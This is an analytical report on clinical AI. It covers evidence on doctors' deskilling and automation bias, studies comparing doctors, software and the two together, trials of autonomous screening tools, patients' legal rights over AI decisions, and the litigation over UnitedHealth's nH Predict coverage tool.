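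Women made up 62% of the patients before and 55% after. Men have more adenomas, so this change should have raised detection and cannot explain the fall. But the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers, The Hospitalist reports. They took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Chance alone would also tend to produce this pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

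The harm to patients is uncertain too. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same in both periods. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after, too few to show whether the number of missed cancers changed. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

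#### The Norwegian trial

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

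| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the software was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps in the last phase than in the first, five found more and two found about the same number.

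The two studies can both be right because they tested different situations. In Poland, the researchers measured doctors in examinations without AI while those doctors were still using it in others. In Norway, doctors were no longer using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when the software was running, which points to a possible mechanism. Doctors who have come to expect a box to appear on the screen may search less widely when the software is off.

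The Polish situation is more common in hospitals. Few hospitals will buy detection software and then remove it, but many will have a room without it, an outage or a patient for whom it works badly.

The Norwegian trial also has limits. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the doctors estimated polyp size themselves. Since the phases came in a fixed order over many months, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds ratios as low as 0.76, where 1 means no change, so a modest decline is possible.

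#### Trainees

A colonoscopy study found the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues compared six doctors in Kraków, three trained with detection software and three without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all done without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%). The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

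The comparison involves 6,000 patients but only three doctors on each side, and the researchers used past records instead of assigning trainees at random. One unusually talented trainee could account for much of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that doctors who learn with AI will be unable to work without it. A box around a polyp shows the trainee what she overlooked and lets her look again. A finished diagnosis or a drafted prescription may teach much less, because the trainee can accept it without seeing how to reach it. The colonoscopy studies don't show whether this is true, or how years of signing drafts affect a family doctor's judgement.

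### Tested remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to make reviewers resist wrong advice without giving up the benefit of right advice.

#### Warning the doctor about doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

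This is a real gain from a simple change to the screen, though its size is uncertain. The trial had no group with error-free advice, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from wrong advice the warning undid. The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors may have improved by deferring to a second piece of software. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the screen would show a green light despite the error.

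#### Withholding advice that is probably wrong

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians from nine US states made treatment decisions about patients with possible acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were alone, increasing both overtreatment and undertreatment. Withholding those predictions restored much of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated.

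The clinicians may have assumed nothing was wrong when the software showed no prediction, and so missed what it failed to flag. Missed treatment rose among clinicians new to AI but not among those who had used it before, so familiarity may help. The test also favored the method, because the researchers knew which predictions were inaccurate and could withhold exactly those, while real software would have to estimate which ones are inaccurate.

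#### Explaining the advice

The 2023 study with the biased model found little benefit from explanations, which are meant to help doctors spot bad recommendations. Adding them reduced the loss of accuracy from 11.3 points to 9.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors wrote in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, that everyday time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

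The wider literature on whether explanations help is mixed, and a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, features such as heatmaps and confidence scores made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy. But 22, including some of the same studies, found that some formats added mental effort or led users to rely on the AI too much.

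#### Sending reviewers to the likeliest errors

A hospital might decide which cases a doctor reviews by using the probabilities that Bao and colleagues' system logs for every option it considers. In a test on the records of 546 emergency admissions, the system diagnosed 86.5% correctly and got about 74 wrong. Only four of those errors were in the half of admissions where it was most confident, so a doctor who reviewed only the other half would see about 70 of them.

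The doctor would see these errors, but nobody has tested whether she would catch them. Bao and colleagues ran the system on past records and did not study reviewers. The four confident errors would also go unreviewed, so the hospital would in effect have delegated half of its diagnoses. The system's confidence may also be less reliable at a hospital with different patients. Even so, this approach comes closest to the last row of the arithmetic above, in which a doctor works carefully on fewer cases.

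#### Deciding first, and giving a reason

Two other safeguards are popular with people who want clinicians to stay in charge. One requires doctors to record their own judgement before they see the software's. The other requires them to write down why they accept or reject its output, as Aiersilan proposes. The randomised trials of 2025 and 2026 described here tested neither, so the case for them is indirect. Automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a written reason makes a doctor more accountable. A recorded first judgement would also let a hospital see which decisions the software changed and whether the changes were improvements, which an override rate cannot show.

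Both safeguards use up the time that the software was meant to save. A doctor who must reach her own diagnosis first will take about as long as she would without AI, so a hospital might require this only for a random sample of cases or for the most dangerous drugs. A rule requiring doctors to give reasons has to cover accepting the software's recommendations as well as rejecting them, or accepting becomes the easier choice.

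## Does AI decide better alone or with a clinician?

Experiments on doctors who review software's advice show how wrong advice affects them, but not how the software would have done alone. To judge whether software has earned the authority to decide without a doctor, we need to score the doctor alone, the software alone and the two together on the same cases. Few researchers collect all three scores, and fewer still follow the patients to see whether they recovered.

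### MIRA against doctors

MIRA is an AI agent that Jakob Kather's group in Dresden built to work inside an electronic health record. The group's paper, *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 (TU Dresden, 2026). MIRA questions the patient, orders and interprets tests, lists possible diagnoses and writes a treatment plan, including prescriptions and hospital admissions. The Decoder reports that it chooses from more than 85,000 options.

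The researchers tested MIRA on 574 past emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. A second AI agent played each patient and disclosed only what the record contained. An answer counted as right if it matched the diagnosis in the record. On a subset of 311 cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time and four experienced specialists 78.1%. A mixed group of residents and specialists was right 71.1% of the time.

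That is a large gap, but the test left out much of emergency medicine. As The Next Web pointed out, none of the patients were real. MIRA works only with text, so it could not press on a painful abdomen or notice that someone looked frightened. The simulated patient's answers came from doctors' and nurses' notes, so a clinician had already decided what was worth recording, and the records contained results only for tests that someone had ordered at the time. Every case had one of eight diagnoses, so the test cannot show how often the software would wrongly diagnose a healthy person or recognise a rare illness.

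The accuracy figure also doesn't account for extra testing. MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, according to *Lekarze kontra sztuczna inteligencja. Nowe systemy zaskoczyły skutecznością*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the newspaper that MIRA's advantage came mainly from illnesses with clear-cut test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. The gap was smaller for pneumonia and urinary infections, which are common and look different from patient to patient.

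Nobody has published which admissions the doctors read, so outsiders cannot check the comparison case by case. Bao and colleagues had to compare their system with the doctors indirectly, by weighting its accuracy in each disease by the number of admissions with that disease the doctors had read.

MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024. Bao and colleagues tested its second version, MIRA-v2, with newer models. On 437 admissions, it was right 92.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5 and 86.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download. On another 109 admissions, the scores were 87.3% and 84.4%, respectively. The newer models do well, but a score on one set of records only roughly predicts the score on another.

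*Nature* also published a study of AMIE, a Google system that manages patients over several visits. In 100 simulated scenarios, AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors on overall reasoning, and its plans were more precise and followed British guidelines more closely. Scoring by guidelines favors software that searches them before it answers, and may penalize a doctor who departs from one for a good reason. A simulation can't show whether the departure would have helped.

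### Why a pair seldom beats its better member

In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of health care. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the pairs beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times by the internist Rajiva Gupta. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

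Larger analyses that go beyond medicine found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, which would lift an average person to about the 70th percentile, but 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

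The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis*, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the human checks on them were small. The finding is more believable because the same team reached it in 2024 with conventional methods and mostly older kinds of AI.

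The 2024 analysis also gives a reason. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs outperformed their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A weaker partner who has the final say tends to pull the result towards their own level.

The usual example in medicine is the 2024 trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians. Their median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors could use the chatbot as they liked, without training, so the trial shows what happens when a hospital hands out a tool without redesigning the work around it.

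Newer models have not closed the gap. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark that includes a randomised study of physicians, found that AI gave doctors modest gains but left them below the best models alone. The doctors exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4. In the transcripts, the assistant made many appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant.

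That last result means the doctors knew things that the software missed. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the same effect in groups. People and models made different kinds of errors, so adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's accuracy, and groups of several people and several models did best. Combining independent answers can keep the best of each, but some of that may be lost when a doctor reads the software's answer and then decides alone.

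### How a reviewer can lower accuracy

Some simple algebra shows when a second look helps. Suppose the software is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Then:

Accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that *c*/*s* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

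| Software right alone | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of the software's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. Her review would raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, but the same review would lower the accuracy of software that is right 95% of the time to about 92%, because better software leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change.

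The experiments with deliberately wrong advice explain why *c* is often low. Doctors also have reasons to override correct advice. Epocrates, summarising an August 2026 article in *JAMA*, reports that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found some aversion to it, most strongly among experts. An expert will overrule software too often if she has learned to distrust it and too seldom if she has learned to trust it, and she can make both mistakes on the same day.

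A hospital can improve these odds by choosing which cases the doctor sees. With Bao and colleagues' system, a doctor reviewing every diagnosis would need to be more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. In the least confident half of cases, where nearly all the errors fell, three times as likely would be enough. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support for dividing the work this way. It found that pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but describes this result as exploratory.

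The formula counts every error equally, but patients would care more about the dangerous ones. Suppose software makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, 10 of which could kill someone. With a reviewer, the total rises to 300, but only 2 of the deadly errors remain. Accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97%, yet the reviewer is still worth having if a deadly error is more than 13.5 times as bad as a minor one, and nearly everyone would say it is. If she instead corrected minor errors and missed the dangerous ones, she would be of little use even though average accuracy improved.

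Average scores are therefore not enough to decide whether to remove the reviewer. Few studies count severe errors separately, but *First, do NOHARM* does. In its first version, from December 2025, the worst-scoring of 31 models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Most of the errors were omissions, such as a test or referral the model failed to suggest. Reviewers are also prone to miss omissions.

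### Evidence from real patients

#### Primary care in Kenya

Gupta writes in Hindustan Times that a trial in Kenya, reported in 2026, found better diagnoses with AI but no significant fall in treatment failures. In a 2025 study with similar results, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an assistant built on GPT-4o. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. At follow-up, 3.8% of their patients did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

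A better diagnosis may not help the patient. Many illnesses seen in primary care clear up whatever the diagnosis. Two diagnoses may call for the same tablets, or the patient may not be able to afford them.

The trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit, because detecting a change in a rare outcome takes many patients. If 30% of diagnoses were wrong and AI cut this to 25%, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of treatments failed and AI cut this to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 in each group. A non-significant result therefore does not show that AI made no difference to patients.

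In both Kenyan studies a clinician still made the decision, so they test decision support and say little about software acting alone.

#### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, software made a narrower decision, which was how many radiologists would read each mammogram. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to one in which an AI program, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

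Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers matter because they tend to be more aggressive, and some are cancers that the radiologists overlooked.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
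|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the results met that standard. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial does not prove that AI lowered it.

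The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have grown and become harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the woman had unnecessary surgery. Later screening rounds will help to separate the two, but the trial has not shown whether using AI reduces deaths.

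A radiologist looked at every scan in MASAI, so it did not test AI reading alone. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) came closer in another Swedish study. They had two radiologists and an AI program read the same 55,581 mammograms in Stockholm and counted the cancers each combination would have found. One radiologist with the AI would have found 261, slightly more than two radiologists (250) or the AI alone (246). But radiologists discussed every scan that any reader flagged before recalling the woman, so even the "AI alone" figure includes human judgement about whom to recall.

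#### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina without symptoms until sight is failing, and many patients skip the yearly eye examination. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

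Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, using staff with no experience of eye photography. The system correctly identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it, judged against a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed photographs. Abràmoff had founded the company that made the system, but the researchers fixed the software and the accuracy it had to reach before the trial began.

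The effect on patients depends on how many of them have the disease. If 100 of every 1,000 people tested have it, the software refers 87 of them, along with 84 healthy people, and tells the other 13, whose eyes are already damaged, to come back in a year. The advantage is that everyone is screened at a clinic they were already visiting. A patient who would otherwise have seen a specialist on time may be worse off, but one who would have seen nobody now has a good chance of having the disease detected.

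The benefit for the second kind of patient has some direct support. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous eye examination at their clinic visit or the usual referral. All of the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second, but the trial did not measure eyesight.

Other companies have since released similar devices, including EyeArt in 2020, but use has been modest. Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 US insurance claims for autonomous retinal screening up to mid-2023, while more than 38 million people in the US have diabetes.

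### Ranking the designs

These studies measured very different things, and the order below runs from the designs that show most about patients to those that show least.

1. A randomised trial that counts recoveries, failures or deaths, as in Kenya. It can show whether patients were better off, provided enough of them took part.
2. A randomised trial that counts something closely tied to health, such as the interval cancers in MASAI. It needs a further argument to get from the marker to the patient's life.
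3. A study in working clinics that checks the software against a trusted reference, such as the 2018 eye trial. It shows accuracy on the patients the device will meet, but not what happens to them afterwards.
4. A replay of past records, as with MIRA. It shows whether software can reach a known answer from information that others collected.
5. A test on written cases, such as the GPT-4 trial. It isolates reasoning, which is why researchers like it, and omits almost everything else.

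Strong and colleagues found that most research on clinicians and AI used short-term measures of task performance, which limits what a pooled analysis of those studies can show about patients.

The trials at the top of the list all kept a clinician in the process. The evidence that AI alone outperforms AI with a clinician comes almost entirely from the bottom two designs. Citing MIRA for autonomy and MASAI for safety therefore combines evidence from two different arrangements. No trial has yet randomly assigned patients to AI alone or AI with a clinician and compared how many got better.

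### Which decisions have evidence for autonomy

| Decision | Evidence for software acting without case-by-case approval | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Refer an adult with diabetes for an eye examination | Good for accuracy, some for completed examinations, none for eyesight | IDx-DR, authorised in 2018 |
| Choose one or two readers for a mammogram | Good for cancers found and missed, none yet for deaths | Transpara, 2021–2022 |
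| Adjust insulin within a clinician's limits | Promising but small | A voice assistant, published in 2023 |
| Renew a stable prescription | Agreement with the vendor's own doctors in Utah | Doctronic, 2026 |
| Diagnose an emergency patient | Past records only | GPT-4o and o1-preview (2024), Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) |
| Choose a first treatment or manage a chronic illness | Simulated patients only | AMIE, built on Google's Gemini models |

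The insulin entry is based on Nayak and colleagues (2023), who randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice assistant or standard care. Patients with the assistant reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while most patients receiving standard care had not reached theirs after eight weeks. The trial was far too small to detect a rare but dangerous overdose.

The decisions with good evidence each have two or three possible outputs, a reference that can show that the software is wrong, and another test due within a year or two for any patient the software wrongly clears. The 52-year-old's original choice between a calcium channel blocker and another six months of exercise has none of these features. Her repeat prescription has some of them, which is why the missing blood-pressure reading in Utah matters so much.

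This evidence also goes out of date. The best-tested systems are the oldest, because it takes years to count interval cancers. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported on them in 2026, when the software it had tested was already an old version. A language model may change several times during a trial of that length. A hospital that wants to assign authority based on performance can keep the tested version and give up the improvements, or accept an update and rely on evidence about an earlier version.

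## Can patients find out, refuse and appeal?

A patient can have no say in a decision made by software, even when the software is accurate. To keep some control, she needs to know that software was used, understand the reason for the result, be able to refuse or ask for a person instead, and be able to get a wrong decision reversed. These are hardest to secure when the software belongs to an insurer, because then neither she nor her doctor makes the decision.

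### What patients can demand in four places

Few laws deal directly with AI in medicine, so patients mostly depend on rules written for other purposes, such as data protection or consent to surgery.

| Place | Learn that AI took part | Get a reason | Refuse, or ask for a person | Have the decision reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if software decides alone | Yes, for the same decisions | Yes, with exceptions | Right to contest it before a person |
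| California and Texas | For some messages and diagnoses | No general right | No right to refuse | No special right in clinics |
| Australia | Yes, under professional guidance | The practitioner must understand the tool | Consent for tools that need personal data | No special right |
| China | No explicit rule | Yes, for the treatment itself | Consent for surgery and "special" treatment | No special right |

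In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but if the decision uses health data, the organisation needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The organisation must also tell the patient that software is making the decision and give her meaningful information about its logic.

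Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a doctor's signature may take a decision outside it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a clinic whose doctors sign every draft after 30 seconds, though it is unsettled how far a ruling on credit applies to medicine.

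In February 2025 the same court held that a person may ask for an intelligible account of how the software used her data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A risk equation such as PREVENT could meet this standard, since a clinic can show the 52-year-old how much her cholesterol raised her score. A clinic that relies on a language model may be unable to explain its result this way. The EU AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical devices.

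Patients in the United States have no general federal right to know that AI was used in their care. Since January 2025, California has required clinics that send patients clinical information written by generative AI to say so and to explain how to reach a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so its value depends on how careful that review is. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Neither state gives patients a right to care without AI.

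Some patients learn about the software afterwards. A legal overview on Mondaq describes a class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. A patient claims that clinicians used an AI note-taking tool to record whole consultations without telling anyone or asking for consent. The claim is based on state privacy law, not on any right concerning medical AI.

In Australia, the body that regulates health practitioners issued guidance in August 2024 that requires them to tell patients when they use AI, and to involve patients in decisions about tools that need their personal data. A patient can complain about a doctor who ignores this. But the guidance is addressed to practitioners, so it does little for someone whose insurer uses an algorithm.

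Article 1219 of China's Civil Code, which is older than the technology, requires medical staff to explain every patient's condition and treatment (Zhang, 2026, *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*). They need explicit consent only for surgery and for "special" examinations and treatments, such as those that are risky, experimental or very expensive for the patient. A doctor who used software to choose the 52-year-old's tablet would therefore have to explain the tablet, but probably not the software.

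Chinese courts judge this duty from the patient's point of view. In one case, a hospital operated properly on a patient's eyelid in 1999 but did not warn of a particular complication, and the court held that the failure to warn was enough to violate the patient's rights. A patient could try the same argument about undisclosed AI if knowing about it would have changed her choice. Zhang would make the duty clearer by sorting medical AI into four levels according to how much it decides, and setting what doctors must disclose at each level. Zhang also warns that doctors may protect themselves by disclosing everything, which would make patients anxious and turn consent into a formality.

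Telling a patient that AI was used does not explain the result. The review *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* (Igoumenidis and Velonaki, 2026) observes that clinicians often cannot explain a recommendation because they do not fully understand the algorithm. It also warns that AI could bring back paternalism if it follows its programmers' values instead of the patient's. A patient could notice this only if someone told her what the software was built to achieve.

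Some decisions are also easier to refuse than others. The 52-year-old can turn down a tablet that software has chosen, but she cannot easily opt out of a tool that sorts a radiologist's list, because her place depends on everyone else's scores. If she opted out, the hospital would still have to put her somewhere on the list, and any place would move other patients up or down.

### How a predicted length of stay can end payment

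The best-documented insurance case concerns nH Predict, software used by naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the US public insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. The first five steps of the process below follow UnitedHealth's account in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), and the sixth follows Medicare's rules.

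1. A hospital discharges a patient to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation.
2. nH Predict uses data on earlier patients to estimate how long she will stay, how much function she will regain and how much help she will need afterwards.
3. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing whether she still needs to be there.
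4. On that date, the coordinator collects her records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may not refuse cover.
5. The medical director, a physician who works for naviHealth, decides whether she still meets Medicare's test. She must need skilled care every day that, in practice, only such a facility can give.
6. If the answer is no, she receives a notice at least two days before payment stops. She can leave, pay for the bed herself, or ask an outside body for a fast review, normally by noon on the day before cover ends.

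On this account, the software can affect the outcome by influencing when someone reviews the case, even though it doesn't refuse care itself. Suppose it predicts 17 days of care for a woman with a broken hip. The coordinator schedules a review for day 16, and the medical director decides that she can continue her exercises at home. If the software had predicted 30 days, the review might have happened two weeks later. In both cases a physician would decide under the same criteria, but the insurer would pay for very different amounts of care.

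The estimate may also be biased, because how long earlier patients stayed depended partly on when their insurers stopped paying. Unless the developers corrected for this, past refusals to pay would make the software predict shorter stays. The algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care had a similar flaw.

### Allegations and rulings in the UnitedHealth case

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Much of what circulates about the suit comes from the complaint, whose allegations no court has tested.

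| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth replies | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refused the care? | nH Predict, in place of physicians | Physicians, without relying on nH Predict | Nothing yet |
| Did staff have to follow the estimate? | Yes, managers set targets and could discipline or dismiss those who missed them | Denies it | Nothing yet, but it must hand over performance and pay records |
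| How often was the tool wrong? | 90% of the time | Denies it | Nothing yet |
| Was the refusal of Mr Lokken's care wrong? | Yes, his doctors thought he needed more | Admits his fractures, the appeals and that later care went uncovered, and disputes the rest | Nothing yet |

The details in the second and fourth rows come from HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, by Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of insurers. He writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of Mr Lokken's rehabilitation, that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and that naviHealth's internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is about five hours. Coordinators had almost no discretion if managers applied the target to each patient, but they had room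 for exceptions if it applied to an average over hundreds of patients. UnitedHealth's formal denials are in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith, survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. If the plaintiffs won on that question, it would not show that the software was inaccurate or that any particular patient needed a longer stay.

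In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026), a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose who sits on its AI review board and what savings it expected on post-acute care from buying naviHealth. But it may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it. So even patients who win a court order may never learn how the software reached its estimate for them.

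According to an October 2024 Senate staff report that the judge cited, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suggestive, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth, its reviewers and its software together, so the rise doesn't show which of them caused it.

The case is still far from trial. The court has not approved a class action, which would let the families represent everyone affected. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for requesting one and December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, because on September 1 the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told the parties to propose new deadlines, according to the court's *Minute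 Entry* (2026). The company had wanted to add a filed-rate defence, the argument that a court may not award damages that would in effect change a price regulators have accepted. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) had objected that the defence came more than a year too late.

Two other large insurers, Humana and Cigna, face similar suits. Humana also used naviHealth. The plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one claim a second. If that is true, the doctors refused these claims without reviewing them. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

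#### The insurers' reply

UnitedHealth argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that Medicare officials accept reviews of this kind as a way to reduce inappropriate care. It describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps coordinators arrange home care and safety equipment before a patient leaves. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, has said the tool is not generative AI, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

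This reply is partly sound. Somebody has to decide when publicly funded care should stop, and a family arranging a stairlift benefits from a realistic discharge date. It hardly matters whether the tool is generative, because a simple formula can control a decision as firmly if staff may not depart from it. It matters more how freely the coordinators and medical directors could disagree with the estimate, and the records that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce should help to show this.

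### How few refusals patients appeal

According to the complaint, UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed, but only about 0.2% of patients who were refused care appealed. Of every 10,000 patients refused care, about 20 appealed and 18 won. Calling this a 90% error rate assumes that the other 9,980 refusals were wrong as often as the ones that were appealed.

Broader figures show the same gap. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on prior authorisation, or approval before treatment, in 2023, and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those. For every 1,000 refusals, about 100 were reversed on appeal and about 880 were never appealed.

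| | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | about 96 |
| Appealed and upheld | about 24 |
| Never appealed | about 880 |

If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong only half as often as those that were appealed, about 450 of the 1,000 would have been wrong, and appeals would have overturned 96 of them. A reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake, because doctors often send better paperwork with the appeal. Even so, the insurer in this example saves money on about 900 of the 1,000 refusals, right or wrong, so it has little financial reason to correct a tool that refuses too much.

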